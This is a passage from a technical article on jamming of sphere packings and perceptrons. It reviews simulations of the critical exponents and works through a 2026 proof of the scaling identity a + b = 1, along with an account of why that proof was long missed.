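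Earlier simulations had seemed compatible with κ = 3/2 because its predictions are hard to distinguish from those for κ = 1.41574. Between pressures of 10^2 and 10^8, the range of the new simulations, Δ falls by more than eight powers of ten, but the two predictions diverge by a factor of only 3.2. In all four dimensions, the data followed the line for 1.41574 more closely. This is good support for the theory but not a precise measurement, because Charbonneau and colleagues compared the data with lines of both slopes and did not give a fitted exponent with an error.

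The constant in front of the power law did not match the theory. In the theory, Δ decreases as 1/d² at a given scaled density, but in the simulations it was roughly the same in every dimension. Charbonneau and colleagues attributed this to eight dimensions still being far from infinite. The exponent seems to reach its infinite-dimensional value at a much lower dimension than the constant does.

Charbonneau and colleagues also looked for signs of the hierarchy of states itself. They took a glass at some starting pressure, compressed it 100 separate times to a pressure of 10^10, and compared the resulting networks of contacts. The networks became more alike smoothly as the starting pressure rose, so the contacts are settled gradually on the way to jamming. If each glass state were a single smooth basin, the network would be settled as soon as the glass formed, and all 100 compressions would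 give the same one. Basins within basins would produce the gradual settling, but this result does not test the exponents.

### Why measurements of θ disagreed

Several groups had measured α, which describes small gaps, in dimensions from 2 to 13, and all found about 0.4. But measurements of θ ranged from 0 to 0.42. The most reliable ones in two dimensions gave 0.18 ± 0.02, far below the replica value of 0.42311. In three dimensions, the results depended on microscopic details of the packing.

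Measuring the forces between hard spheres is difficult because it requires following their collisions. According to the theory, θ can instead be found from the contact peak in g(r), which requires only the spheres' positions. Very close to jamming, the peak has a fixed shape as a function of λ = p(r − σ)/σ, and at large λ it falls off as λ^(−2−θ). Charbonneau and colleagues measured the peak in four dimensions, at pressures from 10^4 to 10^12, and found very good agreement with the theoretical curve. But they could not say how the local motions found by Lerner, Düring and Wyart would affect the peak, so the disagreement over θ remained.

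Charbonneau, Corwin and colleagues resolved it in *Jamming Criticality Revealed by Removing Localized Buckling Excitations* (2014) by sorting the forces into two groups. They made about 100 packings of 16,384 equal spheres in three dimensions and about 100 more in four. Equal discs crystallise in two dimensions, so there they used 100 packings of 4,096 discs, with half the discs in each packing 1.4 times as wide as the rest. They made fewer packings in five to eight dimensions, each with 4,096 spheres.

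To make a packing, they started with soft spheres at about twice the final density. They repeatedly minimized the energy and then shrank the spheres slightly, until the overlaps had almost gone. After removing the rattlers, they kept only packings with exactly (N − 1)d + 1 contacts. For 100 discs, this is 199 contacts, and force balance gives 198 independent equations for the 199 forces. These equations determine the forces up to an overall scale, so even the weakest forces can be calculated from the directions of the contacts instead of from tiny overlaps.

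Charbonneau and colleagues sorted the forces by geometry alone, putting all forces on spheres with d + 1 contacts in one group and the remaining forces in the other. A sphere needs at least d + 1 contacts to be held in place. If it has exactly that many and one of them is weak, the other d must lie almost in a plane through its centre, because otherwise they could not nearly balance each other. This arrangement leads to local buckling, so they called these spheres bucklers.

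Each group of forces followed its own power law in two, three and four dimensions. The forces on spheres with d + 1 contacts were consistent with an exponent of 0.17462, and the other forces with 0.42311. These are the values of θ_l and θ_e that the mechanical relations give for the replica value of α. In three dimensions, packings of 1,024 spheres gave the same result as packings of 16,384.

Mixing the two groups explains the earlier confusion. The lower, local exponent always dominates at sufficiently small forces, but those forces may be far too small to reach. If both distributions have the same prefactor and bucklers account for 10% of the forces, the local exponent dominates only below about 0.00014 of the average force. If bucklers account for 1%, that threshold drops to about a hundred-millionth of the average. Above the crossover, a fit gives an intermediate exponent that depends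 on the number of bucklers. Charbonneau and colleagues found that this mixed exponent was close to θ_l in two dimensions and rose towards θ_e as d increased.

They also counted each sphere's contacts in two to eight dimensions. The share of spheres with d + 1 contacts fell exponentially with d. This decline confirmed the 2014 paper's suggestion that local motions disappear in high dimension, and justified comparing the replica value of θ with θ_e.

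The simulations did not prove the identity. Charbonneau and colleagues wrote that the infinite-dimensional solution "exactly obeys the scaling relations", but at the time the agreement was known only to the five digits of the computed exponents.

### Packings of different sizes

A finite packing has a smallest gap and a weakest force, which cut off its power laws. This cutoff can make a correct exponent look wrong or a wrong one look right. Charbonneau, Corwin and colleagues (2020), in *Finite-size effects in the microscopic critical properties of jammed configurations*, used the effect to test the exponent α. If α = 0.41269, the smallest gap should be about 50 times smaller in a packing with ten times as many spheres, compared with 31 times smaller if α = 0.33. Rescaling the gaps by the right factor should make the curves for packings of different sizes coincide.

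In three dimensions, they approached jamming from below by compressing hard spheres to a pressure above 10^7 and using linear programming to close the remaining gaps, and from above by decompressing soft spheres. For each packing size, their packings contained a total of about 2.2 million spheres from below and 5.5 million from above.

The results from the two sides agreed. The extended forces followed the predicted power law over at least three powers of ten and did not visibly depend on system size. The gaps depended strongly on system size, but rescaling with α = 0.41269 brought the curves together over almost seven powers of ten. At the smallest values, both distributions departed from the power law and became flat. Charbonneau and colleagues attributed this to each packing having one more contact than degrees of freedom.

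In the replica theory, a contact force is essentially a negative gap, so gaps and forces should be correlated over the same distances. The simulations suggest that gaps are correlated over much longer distances than forces, which surprised the researchers. No theory yet explains why.

They repeated the test on three other kinds of packing. The first was two-dimensional, with discs whose sizes varied by 20%. The second was a nearly perfect crystal of spheres stacked like oranges, with sizes varying by 3%. The third was the Mari-Kurchan model, in which the distance between two spheres is measured after shifting one of them by a random vector, chosen once for each pair. As a result, two neighbours of the same sphere are almost never neighbours of each other. High dimension has the same effect, so this model imitates the infinite-dimensional theory with spheres in only three dimensions.

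| Packing | Small gaps (α) | Extended forces (θ_e) | Local forces (θ_l) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spheres, 3D | agrees with 0.41269 | agrees with 0.42311 | agrees with 0.17 |
| Discs of varying size, 2D | agrees, with a logarithmic correction | agrees | agrees |
| Near-crystal, 3D | about 0.33 | agrees over a short range | no power law |
| Mari-Kurchan, 3D | agrees after rescaling | agrees | about 0 |

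The entry for gaps in the Mari-Kurchan model needs some caution. The curves for different sizes coincide when rescaled with the predicted α, but their slope does not yet match the prediction. Spheres in this model are crowded by many large neighbours, which makes the system behave as if it were much smaller. Charbonneau and colleagues estimate that the slope would match only in systems orders of magnitude larger. In two dimensions the logarithmic correction has its own exponent, which they fitted because no theory predicts it.

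The agreement in two and three dimensions is puzzling. Exponents from infinite-dimensional theories usually fail in low dimensions, where long-distance fluctuations change them. The jamming exponents, however, seem to hold down to two dimensions. Charbonneau and colleagues suggested that the absence of thermal motion at jamming or the long range of elastic forces may be responsible, but they could not explain the agreement.

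### The perceptron as a packing problem

The perceptron is one of the simplest models in machine learning. It sorts patterns into two classes using a list of N adjustable numbers, the weights, which form a vector x of fixed length √N. Training it means finding weights that classify M given patterns correctly. If ξ is one of the patterns, the requirement is

h = (ξ·x)/√N − w > 0,

where w is the margin by which the pattern has to be on the right side. Each of the M patterns adds one such inequality. When there are few of them, many choices of x satisfy them all. With more patterns or a larger margin, the set of solutions shrinks, and beyond some point there are none.

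Franz and Parisi (2015) interpret this as a packing problem in *The simplest model of jamming*. The vector x is the position of a single particle on a high-dimensional sphere. Each pattern is an obstacle at a fixed random position, and the inequality keeps the particle a minimum distance from it. The variable h is the gap between the particle and the obstacle. The particle is jammed when the set of solutions shrinks to a point. The inequalities that hold with h = 0 are its contacts. Since there are N coordinates, the system is isostatic if it has N contacts.

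The sign of w determines whether the region allowed by a single inequality is convex. On a globe, a positive w allows a region smaller than a hemisphere, such as everything north of 10°N. The shortest route between any two allowed points stays inside this region, so it is convex. A negative w allows a region larger than a hemisphere, such as everything north of 10°S. This region is not convex, because the shortest route between two points at 5°S on opposite sides of the globe crosses the South Pole, which is forbidden. The overlap of many convex regions is also convex and therefore in one piece, while non-convex regions can overlap in many separate pieces.

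In machine learning the margin w is normally positive, and Franz and Parisi found that the jammed perceptron then has fewer than N contacts. Their formulas give about 44 contacts for every 100 coordinates at w = 1. The density of small gaps stays finite as h goes to zero, so there is no power law with a nontrivial exponent, and jamming in this convex case is not critical.

For negative w, jamming looks as it does for spheres. The solutions break up into a continuous hierarchy described by fullRSB, the number of contacts equals N, and both power laws appear, with α = 0.41269 and θ = 0.42311. If w is below about −2.05, the solutions are expected to break up first in the one-step way and then go through a Gardner transition before jamming, as they do for spheres.

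Franz and Parisi tested the result by simulating 50 to 400 weights. They started from random weights, minimised the violation of the inequalities, and reduced w until the violation was almost zero. The distribution of weak forces was compatible with θ = 0.42311. Franz and colleagues later extended the simulations to 1,600 weights. These searches do not find the densest possible jammed states, so the exponents again seem not to depend on how a system was jammed.

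The exponents agree because both problems lead to the same equations in the matching region, apart from the unit of t. Multiplying t by √(κ/(κ − 1)), about 1.85, converts the sphere version into the one that Franz and colleagues use. (In their condition that fixes κ, the factor 1 − f is misprinted as 1 + f.) Outside the matching region the two problems differ, and so do their distributions of large gaps and strong forces.

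The identity was also unproved for the perceptron. Franz and Parisi reported that the relation α = 1/(2 + θ) "is verified within numerical errors". They also adapted Wyart's stability argument to the perceptron and got the same bound as for spheres. The bound again becomes an equality only if marginal stability is assumed.

### Isostatic without power laws

Franz and Parisi tested whether the power laws follow from isostaticity alone by making a small change to the perceptron. They let the length of x vary and added a random constant to each inequality. The search for the largest possible w then becomes a random linear programming problem, which is always convex.

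The modified model is isostatic, and its replica solution is marginally stable. But its replicas remain symmetric, so there is no hierarchy, and the density of gaps stays finite as their size approaches zero. Simulations agreed with the calculation.

So neither isostaticity nor a vanishing replicon is enough to produce the exponents of jamming, which also require the continuous hierarchy of solutions. This is consistent with the condition D = 2N, which depends on the same hierarchy.

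### Approaching from the unsatisfiable side

Franz and colleagues also studied the perceptron beyond jamming, where the inequalities cannot all hold and the best x violates some of them slightly. These violations correspond to the overlaps between compressed soft spheres. They found that the number of contacts in excess of N grows as the square root of the pressure, and that the energy grows as the square of the pressure. Both results match simulations of soft spheres.

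Franz and colleagues argued for a = 1 − κ/2 indirectly, in only a few lines, from the crossover between two scaling solutions. They could confirm the relation from the jamming equations only numerically, and wrote that it "would therefore be nice to have a more direct analytical proof".

The argument uses a quantity χ, which tells how far apart two solutions are at a low temperature T through 1 − q = χT. It becomes infinite as the system approaches jamming from the unsatisfiable side. If the crossover is at q = q*, joining the two solutions there gives

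χ ~ (1 − q*)^(a/κ − 1/2).

The pressure provides the other estimate. An exact relation at zero temperature shows that close to jamming the pressure is proportional to 1/χ². The pressure is also the average violation, which follows from the part of the distribution at negative h. For both to be true,

χ ~ (1 − q*)^((1 − κ)/κ).

The two powers must be equal, so a/κ − 1/2 = (1 − κ)/κ. Multiplying by κ and rearranging gives a = 1 − κ/2. Since b = κ/2, it follows that a + b = 1.

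Franz and colleagues called this "an independent proof". It is a strong argument by the usual standards of theoretical physics, and because spheres have the same scaling equations, it would also settle the identity for them. But it assumes that the two solutions join directly at q*, and it does not show how the identity follows from the jamming equations alone.

### How far the universality extends

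Systems with the same critical exponents belong to the same universality class. Franz and Parisi conjectured that jamming's universality class contains a large family of problems with continuous variables and non-convex inequalities. In 2017, Franz and colleagues repeated the conjecture, said they could not prove it, and cited a test on perceptrons whose inequalities involve several variables at once. By 2020, Charbonneau and colleagues had added neural networks and statistical inference problems to the list. They also cited work showing that the exponents stay the same when the force between particles jumps at contact.

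This meant that the identity had little to do with spheres, since the dimension of space, the density and the shape of the obstacles all drop out before a and c are determined. An explanation therefore had to come from the scaling equations, and it would cover every model that leads to them. Parisi and Zamponi accordingly begin their 2026 proof with the equations for J and p1 and the condition D = 2N, and they use the fullRSB flow only to select the correct solution for J.

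Jammed packings of very slightly elongated particles are not isostatic, so they do not belong to the class. Systems so narrow that they are almost one-dimensional also have different critical behaviour.

The near-crystals are a more surprising exception, because they are frictionless spheres with the same number of contacts as the disordered packings. Their α of about 0.33 violates Wyart's bound, which requires α to be at least 0.413 for θ_e = 0.42311. Charbonneau and colleagues point out that the bound implicitly assumes uncorrelated positions, which a crystal lattice does not have. The Mari-Kurchan model violates the other bound, α ≥ (1 − θ_l)/2, because a θ_l of zero would require α to be at least 0.5. This model has no lattice that could explain the violation, and Charbonneau and colleagues left it unexplained.

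Neither case is a counterexample to a + b = 1. Local forces do not appear in the scaling equations, and the replica theory of hard spheres describes disordered packings, not crystals. In a near-crystal, the relation α = 1/(2 + θ) between the gap and force exponents fails, but a and b are not defined, so the identity does not apply.

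## The proof, step by step

Parisi and Zamponi multiply the equation for p1 by a well-chosen function and integrate over all t, without solving the equations for J and p1. This gives a relation between a, b, c and the three integrals K, N and D. The condition D = 2N reduces the relation to (1 − a − b)K = 0, so a + b = 1 if K is not zero. The rest of the proof shows that K is positive.

The proof starts from two differential equations and one condition. Here H is short for H(−t), which is 1 for negative t and 0 for positive t.

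(c/2) J'' = −[b − cH] t J' + J − H + (c²/4)(J')²

(c/2) p1'' = (a − cH) p1 + [b − cH] t p1' − (c²/2)(p1 J')'

D = 2N

The exponent b stands for (1 + c)/2, and the integrals run over all t:

K = ∫ p1 f(1 − f) dt, N = ∫ p1 f²(1 − f) dt, D = ∫ p1 (f')² dt, with f = H + (c/2)J''.

Only the condition D = 2N, which comes from the vanishing replicon, fixes c at 0.41574.

### An equation for f

The three integrals contain f, but the differential equations contain J. Differentiating the equation for J twice gives the equation for f that the proof needs.

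Moving H to the left-hand side of the first equation turns that side into f:

f = J − [b − cH] t J' + (c²/4)(J')².

On either side of t = 0, H is a constant, so the bracket is too. Differentiating once gives

f' = J' − [b − cH](J' + tJ'') + (c²/2) J'J'',

and differentiating again gives

f'' = J'' − [b − cH](2J'' + tJ''') + (c²/2)[(J'')² + J'J'''].

The higher derivatives of J are easy to replace. By the definition of f, (c/2)J'' = f − H and (c/2)J''' = f'. Multiplying the last line by c/2 and substituting leaves

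(c/2) f'' = (1 − 2b + 2cH)(f − H) + c(f − H)² + (c²/2) J'f' − [b − cH] t f'.

The first two terms on the right simplify because 1 − 2b = −c. For positive t, where H = 0, they are

−cf + cf² = −cf(1 − f).

For negative t, where H = 1, they are

c(f − 1) + c(f − 1)² = c(f − 1)f = −cf(1 − f).

Both sides give the same expression, so one equation covers them:

(c/2) f'' = −cf(1 − f) + (c²/2) J'f' − [b − cH] t f'.

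Parisi and Zamponi use this equation twice, once to derive the relation between the integrals and once to show that f cannot exceed 1. The terms without f' combine into the product f(1 − f) only because b is exactly (1 + c)/2.

### Why f is smooth at t = 0

The next part of the proof integrates by parts across t = 0, which would produce extra terms if f or its slope jumped there. The definition of f contains a step, but f is continuous because J'' rises by 2/c where H drops by 1. J' is also continuous, and we still have to check f' and f''.

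Two terms in the formula for f' jump. The bracket b − cH rises from b − c to b, which changes −[b − cH]J' by −cJ'(0). J'' rises by 2/c, which changes (c²/2)J'J'' by (c²/2) × (2/c) × J'(0) = cJ'(0). The two changes cancel, so f' is continuous as well.

Finally, the equation for f gives f'' in terms of f, f' and J', which are all continuous, and the bracket is multiplied by t, which is zero at the jump. So f'' is continuous too.

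These cancellations have a simple origin. The step entered the theory when Charbonneau and colleagues split the function L into a half-parabola and a remainder ĵ. The flow equation for L has no step in it. If we put the two pieces back together in the scaled variables, as ψ = t²H/2 + (c/2)J, the equation for J becomes

(c/2) ψ'' = ψ − b t ψ' + (c/2)(ψ')²,

in which H no longer appears. Its solution is smooth everywhere, and f is simply ψ''.

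The function p1 also has a continuous second derivative, because the jumps in two terms of its equation at t = 0 cancel: one is +c p1(0) and the other is −c p1(0).

### Multiplying by a test function

A differential equation holds at every t, so we can multiply it by any function ξ(t), called a test function, and integrate to get an equation between numbers. This is useful because integration by parts can move the derivatives from p1, which we know little about, to ξ, which we can choose.

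For the three terms with derivatives of p1, integration by parts gives

∫ p1'' ξ dt = ∫ p1 ξ'' dt,

∫ [b − cH] t p1' ξ dt = −∫ p1 [b − cH](ξ + tξ') dt,

∫ (p1 J')' ξ dt = −∫ p1 J' ξ' dt.

The boundary terms at the two ends must vanish, which requires ξ and ξ' to go to zero quickly there. At t = 0, no boundary term remains as long as ξ and ξ' are continuous. The jump in the bracket of the second line contributes nothing, again because of the factor t.

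Inserting these results into the equation for p1 and moving everything to one side gives

∫ p1 { (c/2)ξ'' − (a − cH)ξ + [b − cH](ξ + tξ') − (c²/2)J'ξ' } dt = 0.

The terms −(a − cH)ξ and [b − cH]ξ contain cH with opposite signs, so together they are just (b − a)ξ:

∫ p1 { (c/2)ξ'' + (b − a)ξ + [b − cH] t ξ' − (c²/2)J'ξ' } dt = 0.

This is true for every suitable ξ. Most choices produce new integrals that appear nowhere else in the theory and are therefore useless.

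### The two cancellations

Parisi and Zamponi choose

ξ = f(1 − f).

It is zero where f is 0 or 1, so it is nonzero only in the matching region. Far from t = 0 it decays about as fast as a bell curve, while p1 follows a power law. All the integrals therefore converge, and the boundary terms disappear.

The derivatives of ξ are

ξ' = (1 − 2f) f' and ξ'' = (1 − 2f) f'' − 2(f')².

We multiply ξ'' by c/2 and replace (c/2)f'' with the right-hand side of the equation for f:

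(c/2) ξ'' = (1 − 2f) { −cf(1 − f) + (c²/2)J'f' − [b − cH] t f' } − c(f')².

The terms with J'f' and with tf' now meet their opposites in the integral:

| Term | From (c/2)ξ'' | From the rest of the integral |
|---|---|---|
| With J'f' | +(c²/2)(1 − 2f) J'f' | −(c²/2)(1 − 2f) J'f' |
| With tf' | −[b − cH](1 − 2f) t f' | +[b − cH](1 − 2f) t f' |

Both rows add up to zero. This removes J and t from the calculation, and the step H disappears with them. What remains inside the integral, apart from the factor p1, is

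(b − a) f(1 − f) − c(1 − 2f) f(1 − f) − c(f')².

Multiplying out 1 − 2f turns this into

(b − a − c) f(1 − f) + 2c f²(1 − f) − c(f')².

Integrated against p1, the three pieces are multiples of K, N and D:

(b − a − c)K + 2cN − cD = 0.

Since c = 2b − 1, the combination b − a − c equals 1 − a − b. The result is

c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K.

### Why this test function works

The cancellations may look like luck, but they happen because the equations for f and p1 contain the same drift. If we write

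v = (c²/2)J' − [b − cH] t,

the two equations become

(c/2) f'' − v f' = −cf(1 − f),

(c/2) p1'' + (v p1)' = (a − b) p1.

Integration by parts turns the left-hand side of the second equation into the form of the first. The two equations are related because the force L', which moves the gaps in the flow equation for P̂, also appears in the flow equation for L.

It follows that the drift cancels for any test function that depends on t only through f. Let ξ = G(f), where G is a smooth function with derivatives G' and G'' with respect to f. The same steps lead to

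∫ p1 { (b − a) G − c f(1 − f) G' + (c/2) G'' (f')² } dt = 0.

The integral D contains (f')² with no other factor of f, so G'' must be constant and G is quadratic. G must also vanish at f = 0 and f = 1, because the integrals would otherwise diverge. G is therefore a multiple of f(1 − f).

### How far a + b is from 1

Nothing in the derivation used D = 2N. The relation between the integrals therefore holds for every c between 0 and 1, and as long as K is not zero, we can solve it for the sum:

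a + b = 1 − c(D − 2N)/K.

When the marginal-stability condition fails, the difference between D and 2N measures how far a + b is from 1. For example, if a trial value c = 0.5 gave a + b = 1.10, D − 2N would have to be −0.2K. Both a and b rise with c, so a + b is below 1 and D is larger than 2N when c is below 0.41574, and both inequalities reverse when c is above that value.

This explains the coincidence that Charbonneau and colleagues saw in 2014. The differences 1 − a − b and D − 2N are proportional, so they vanish at the same c.

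The relation also holds for solutions p1 that change sign, each with its own value of a. If K is nonzero for these solutions, the relation explains Parisi and Zamponi's unpublished numerical result for a p1 with one change of sign. They think K is probably nonzero in general but prove this only for the positive p1.

Inserting D = 2N leaves

(1 − a − b)K = 0.

If K were zero, this equation would hold for any a and b. In numerical solutions, f lies strictly between 0 and 1, which makes K positive. But for a proof that does not rely on a computer, the bounds on f must follow from the equations.

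### The upper bound on f

The equation for f is simple at any point where the curve is level. There f' = 0, so both terms with f' vanish and c drops out:

f'' = −2f(1 − f).

The value of f at such a point determines which way the curve bends:

| Value of f | f'' | The level point can be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | +0.48 | only a minimum |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | only a maximum |
| −0.2 | +0.48 | only a minimum |

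Suppose f exceeded 1 somewhere. Since f goes to 1 on the far left and to 0 on the far right, it would reach a highest value above 1 at some finite t. The curve is level at its highest point and cannot bend upwards there. But f'' is positive whenever f is above 1. This contradiction shows that f never exceeds 1.

The same argument fails for the lower bound. If f dropped below 0, it would have a negative minimum. The equation makes f'' positive there, which is consistent with a minimum, so there is no contradiction.

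The equation alone cannot close this gap, because the extra solutions for J also satisfy it, and their f does become negative. Parisi and Zamponi label the solutions J0, J1, J2 and so on by the number of nodes of f, the points where it passes through zero. J0, which has no nodes, is the correct branch. For all the others, f(1 − f) is negative wherever f is negative, so K is a sum of positive and negative contributions that could cancel.

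To prove that J0 is the solution that emerges at large y, we have to go back to the flow equations.

### An equation from population biology

Before the scaling limit, the counterpart of f is the stiffness fraction F(y,h) = −γL''. Its equation follows from the flow equation for L,

∂L/∂y = (γ̇/2y) [L'' + y(L')²],

where a prime now means a derivative with respect to h. Differentiating twice with respect to h gives

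∂L''/∂y = (γ̇/2y) L'''' + γ̇ [(L'')² + L'L'''].

By the product rule, ∂F/∂y = −γ̇L'' − γ ∂L''/∂y. Writing everything in terms of F, we get

∂F/∂y = (γ̇/2y) F'' + γ̇ L'F' + (γ̇/γ) F(1 − F).

The F in the last term comes from −γ̇L'', and the −F² comes from (L'')². Parisi and Zamponi obtain the same equation from the flow of ĵ, where they have to keep track of the step function.

γ decreases as y increases, so γ̇ is negative. Read in the direction of increasing y, the first term would be diffusion with a negative coefficient, which sharpens every wrinkle instead of smoothing it. But the flow of L starts at the innermost level, y = 1/m, and runs down to y = 1. If τ = 1/m − y measures the progress in that direction, all the coefficients have the right sign:

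∂F/∂τ = (|γ̇|/2y) F'' + |γ̇| L'F' + (|γ̇|/γ) F(1 − F).

Apart from the drift term in the middle, this is the Fisher-KPP equation, named after the biologist Ronald Fisher and the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov, Ivan Petrovsky and Nikolai Piskunov, who studied it in 1937. Fisher used it to describe how an advantageous gene spreads through a population living along a line. In his model, F is the share of individuals at a given place who carry the gene, the diffusion term represents their movements, and F(1 − F) represents the gene's advantage. Growth is fastest when half the population has the gene, and stops when nobody has it (F = 0) or everybody does (F = 1).

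A share must lie between 0 and 1, and the proof depends on the fact that the equation preserves these limits. The equation for f is the same equation written in the scaling variable t, but it no longer contains information about where the flow started, so it also allows solutions with negative f.

### Keeping F between 0 and 1

At jamming, m goes to zero and the flow starts from ĵ = 0. The starting profile is then F = H(−h), which is 1 for touching pairs and 0 for separated ones. This profile lies within the limits at every h.

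A glass at finite pressure starts from a smooth curve instead of a step, and this curve also stays within the limits. At the innermost level, 1 − F is the variance of a pair's gap with overlaps excluded, divided by its variance with overlaps allowed. Cutting off one side of a bell curve makes it narrower, so this ratio is between 0 and 1. At h = 0 the ratio is 0.36, which gives F = 0.64.

An argument called the maximum principle explains why F does not leave the range later. Suppose its lowest point has just reached 0. The curve is level there, so the drift term is zero. It bends upwards or is flat, so the diffusion term is positive or zero. The growth term is zero because F is zero. So ∂F/∂τ is not negative, and F has no tendency to go below 0. At a highest point that has just reached 1, the signs are reversed, and F has no tendency to go above 1.

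Parisi and Zamponi sketch this argument and cite textbooks for the details. One detail matters because "not negative" includes zero, so F might still slip through at a point where all three terms vanish. A standard trick excludes this. Let r = |γ̇|/γ be the growth coefficient, and define W = e^(−λτ) F with a constant λ larger than r(1 − F) everywhere. The equation for W has the same diffusion and drift terms, but its last term is

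[r(1 − F) − λ] W,

with a negative bracket. If F became negative at some stage, so would W. Then W would have a lowest value, over all h and over all τ up to that stage, and this value would be negative. At that point the drift term is zero, the diffusion term is not negative, and the last term, a product of two negative numbers, is strictly positive. So W is increasing there, which means that it was even lower a moment before. This contradicts the assumption that the value was the lowest. The same argument applied to 1 − F gives the upper limit.

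(The argument needs the lowest point to be at a finite h. This is the case if F keeps its limits of 1 on the far left and 0 on the far right throughout the flow, which is also standard for equations of this kind.)

Equivalently, F = 0 and F = 1 are solutions of the equation, and two solutions that start in a certain order stay in that order, so a solution that starts between the two constants stays between them. This step is routine in research on such equations. For example, *Nonlocal Fisher–KPP propagation with heavy tails* (2026) compares solutions with the same two constants for a nonlocal version of the equation, in which distant points affect each other directly.

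If the scaling limit exists, F becomes f in that limit, so f also lies between 0 and 1. The flow therefore selects J0, the solution without nodes.

### Why K is positive

The integrand of K is p1 f(1 − f). The bounds on f show that f(1 − f) is never negative. It cannot be zero everywhere either, since f is continuous and must take every value between 1 and 0.

The other factor, p1, is positive everywhere. It is proportional to a probability density, so it is never negative. Suppose it were zero at some point t*. Its slope would be zero there too, because otherwise p1 would be negative on one side of t*. By the Picard-Lindelöf theorem, a linear second-order equation like the one for p1 has only one solution with a given value and slope at a given point. If both are zero, that solution is p1 = 0 for all t, which contradicts the power laws at the two ends, where p1 is positive.

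Similar reasoning shows that f never reaches 0 or 1. If it touched either value at a finite t, its slope there would be zero, and it would then equal that value for all t. This is impossible because its limits at the two ends are different. So f lies strictly between 0 and 1, where the equation allows no minimum, and f must therefore decrease as t increases. This makes the integrand of K positive at every t, so K is positive.

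The complete argument fits in four lines:

1. The equations for J and p1 imply c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K for every c.
2. The vanishing replicon implies D = 2N, so (1 − a − b)K = 0.
3. The flow keeps f between 0 and 1, and p1 is positive, so K > 0.
4. Therefore a + b = 1.

### What the identity means for pairs of spheres

The same cancellation also works directly in the flow equations, where it has a more physical meaning. At each level y, let

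S(y) = ∫ e^h P̂ F(1 − F) dh.

Pairs that are clearly touching or clearly apart contribute almost nothing to S, and pairs with F = 1/2 contribute most. S therefore measures how many pairs are borderline.

To see how S changes with y, we first differentiate the integral of e^h P̂ F. After integration by parts, the diffusion and drift terms from P̂ cancel those from F, which leaves only the growth term:

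d/dy ∫ e^h P̂ F dh = (γ̇/γ) S.

Marginal stability requires the integral of e^h P̂ F² to equal 2/φ̂ at every level, so its derivative is zero. Subtracting it from the left-hand side turns the integral into S:

dS/dy = (γ̇/γ) S.

So S is proportional to γ. As y grows, the borderline pairs become rarer at the same rate as γ, which falls as y^(−c). These pairs all lie in the matching region, and their number scales as the region's height times its width, y^a × y^(−b). The two rates agree only if b − a = c. Substituting c = 2b − 1 gives a + b = 1.

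With the 2014 exponents, the area of the matching region shrinks by a factor of 2.6 when y grows tenfold. The peak of touching spheres, whose width is proportional to γ, narrows by the same factor.

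## Why the proof was missed between 2014 and 2026

The proof starts from equations that Parisi and Zamponi had helped to write down in 2013, and its main tool is integration by parts. There is little evidence of why they needed twelve years to find it. What we know about the search comes from one paragraph in the 2026 paper and a few remarks to journalists, all from after the proof was found. None of these describes a specific failed calculation. The group's earlier papers and talks show which methods it was using but hardly mention the search.

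### What the authors remember

At the end of their paper, Parisi and Zamponi ask why they had not seen the proof earlier, and answer "Difficult to say." They had believed that a deep, direct relation connected the functions p1 and J, but could not find it. They never tried multiplying the equation for p1 by a test function and integrating. They think they neglected this simple approach because they were looking for something deeper, and that the many cancellations made it hard to see.

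In the interview with Physics World, Zamponi also described the search as one for a complicated solution, such as a hidden symmetry. According to Live Science, Wyart's separate derivation of the relation led the group to think they needed "entirely new physical concepts" to link the two theories and explain the sum. Lee (2026), in *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say*, quotes a press statement with a similar account, in which researchers spent years looking for a proof because they were convinced that a deeper structure lay behind the relation.

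A relation between two functions, a symmetry and a new physical concept are different things to look for, and the accounts don't record who looked for which, or when. In all of them, the group expected a deeper reason than a short calculation with the known equations. Even this may be unreliable, because people who have just seen a simple answer may remember their own attempts as more complicated than they were.

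The 2017 perceptron paper fits this account only in part. Franz and colleagues, including Parisi and Zamponi, thought that a proof from the scaling equations must be possible in principle, so they did not regard new physics as strictly necessary. They also had the indirect argument for a + b = 1 from the other side of the jamming transition. The 2026 paper does not cite it. Live Science reports a decade without progress towards a reason for the identity, but the indirect argument was surely some progress, even if it was not the proof they wanted.

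### The solution with one node

Parisi and Zamponi mention one clue that the group had never published. They had checked the identity numerically for a p1 with one node, a point where the function passes through zero. Such a p1 is like an overtone of the positive solution and has its own value of a.

Testing the identity on the one-node solution requires repeating the search for c with this p1 in the integrals N and D. The search ends at a different c, but a + b is again 1. The toy model with J = 0 gives a rough idea of the difference in c. Its one-node solution satisfies a + b = 1 near c = 0.615, where a is about 0.19 and b about 0.81, compared with c = 0.406 for the positive solution. The real J will shift these values somewhat.

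Parisi and Zamponi do not say what they concluded from the check, so what follows is inference. The one-node solution is negative in places, so it cannot be a probability density and describes no packing. If the identity still holds for it, the reason is unlikely to involve the forces, contacts or stability of real packings, and it cannot depend on anything special about the value 0.41574. The two cases share the linear equation for p1 and the condition D = 2N. This suggests a general relation between integrals of p1 in which D − 2N is proportional to 1 − a − b, and the proof contains such a relation.

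In hindsight, the check gave a good reason not to look for new physical concepts, but it did not rule out a hidden relation between p1 and J, because J also changes with c.

### Obstacles in the equations

The authors' explanation can be compared with the mathematics, which does put several obstacles in the way. (Apart from the cancellations and the split between two conditions, which Parisi and Zamponi mention themselves, this list comes from the equations and not from anything they have said about their attempts.)

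One obstacle is that nobody has a formula for J or p1. The proof works without one because it uses only the relation between K, N and D and the fact that K is positive.

Neither a(c) nor c has a known formula, so nobody could derive expressions for a and b and add them. In the equation for p1, however, a is only a constant that multiplies p1. After the integration, a multiplies only K, which makes it possible to solve for a without knowing how it depends on c.

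The identity also depends on two separate conditions, one that selects a(c) and one that fixes c. Parisi and Zamponi remark that it is compatible with both but not obvious from either. The proof avoids this difficulty by using a more general relation between D − 2N and 1 − a − b, which holds for every c.

Researchers could have found a hint of this relation numerically. The 2014 search produced values of a, b, N and D for every trial value of c. Comparing D − 2N with 1 − a − b at the wrong values of c would have shown that the two always have the same sign. But everyone was looking at the right c, where both are zero and the comparison shows nothing. Even with the comparison, someone would have had to recognise K in the ratio between the two.

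Finally, there are infinitely many test functions, and most of them lead nowhere. A natural first guess is J(1 − J), which also vanishes at both ends. The same steps then give

∫ p1 { (b − a)J(1 − J) + (1 − 2J)(J − H) − c(J')² − (c²/4)(1 − 2J)(J')² } dt = 0.

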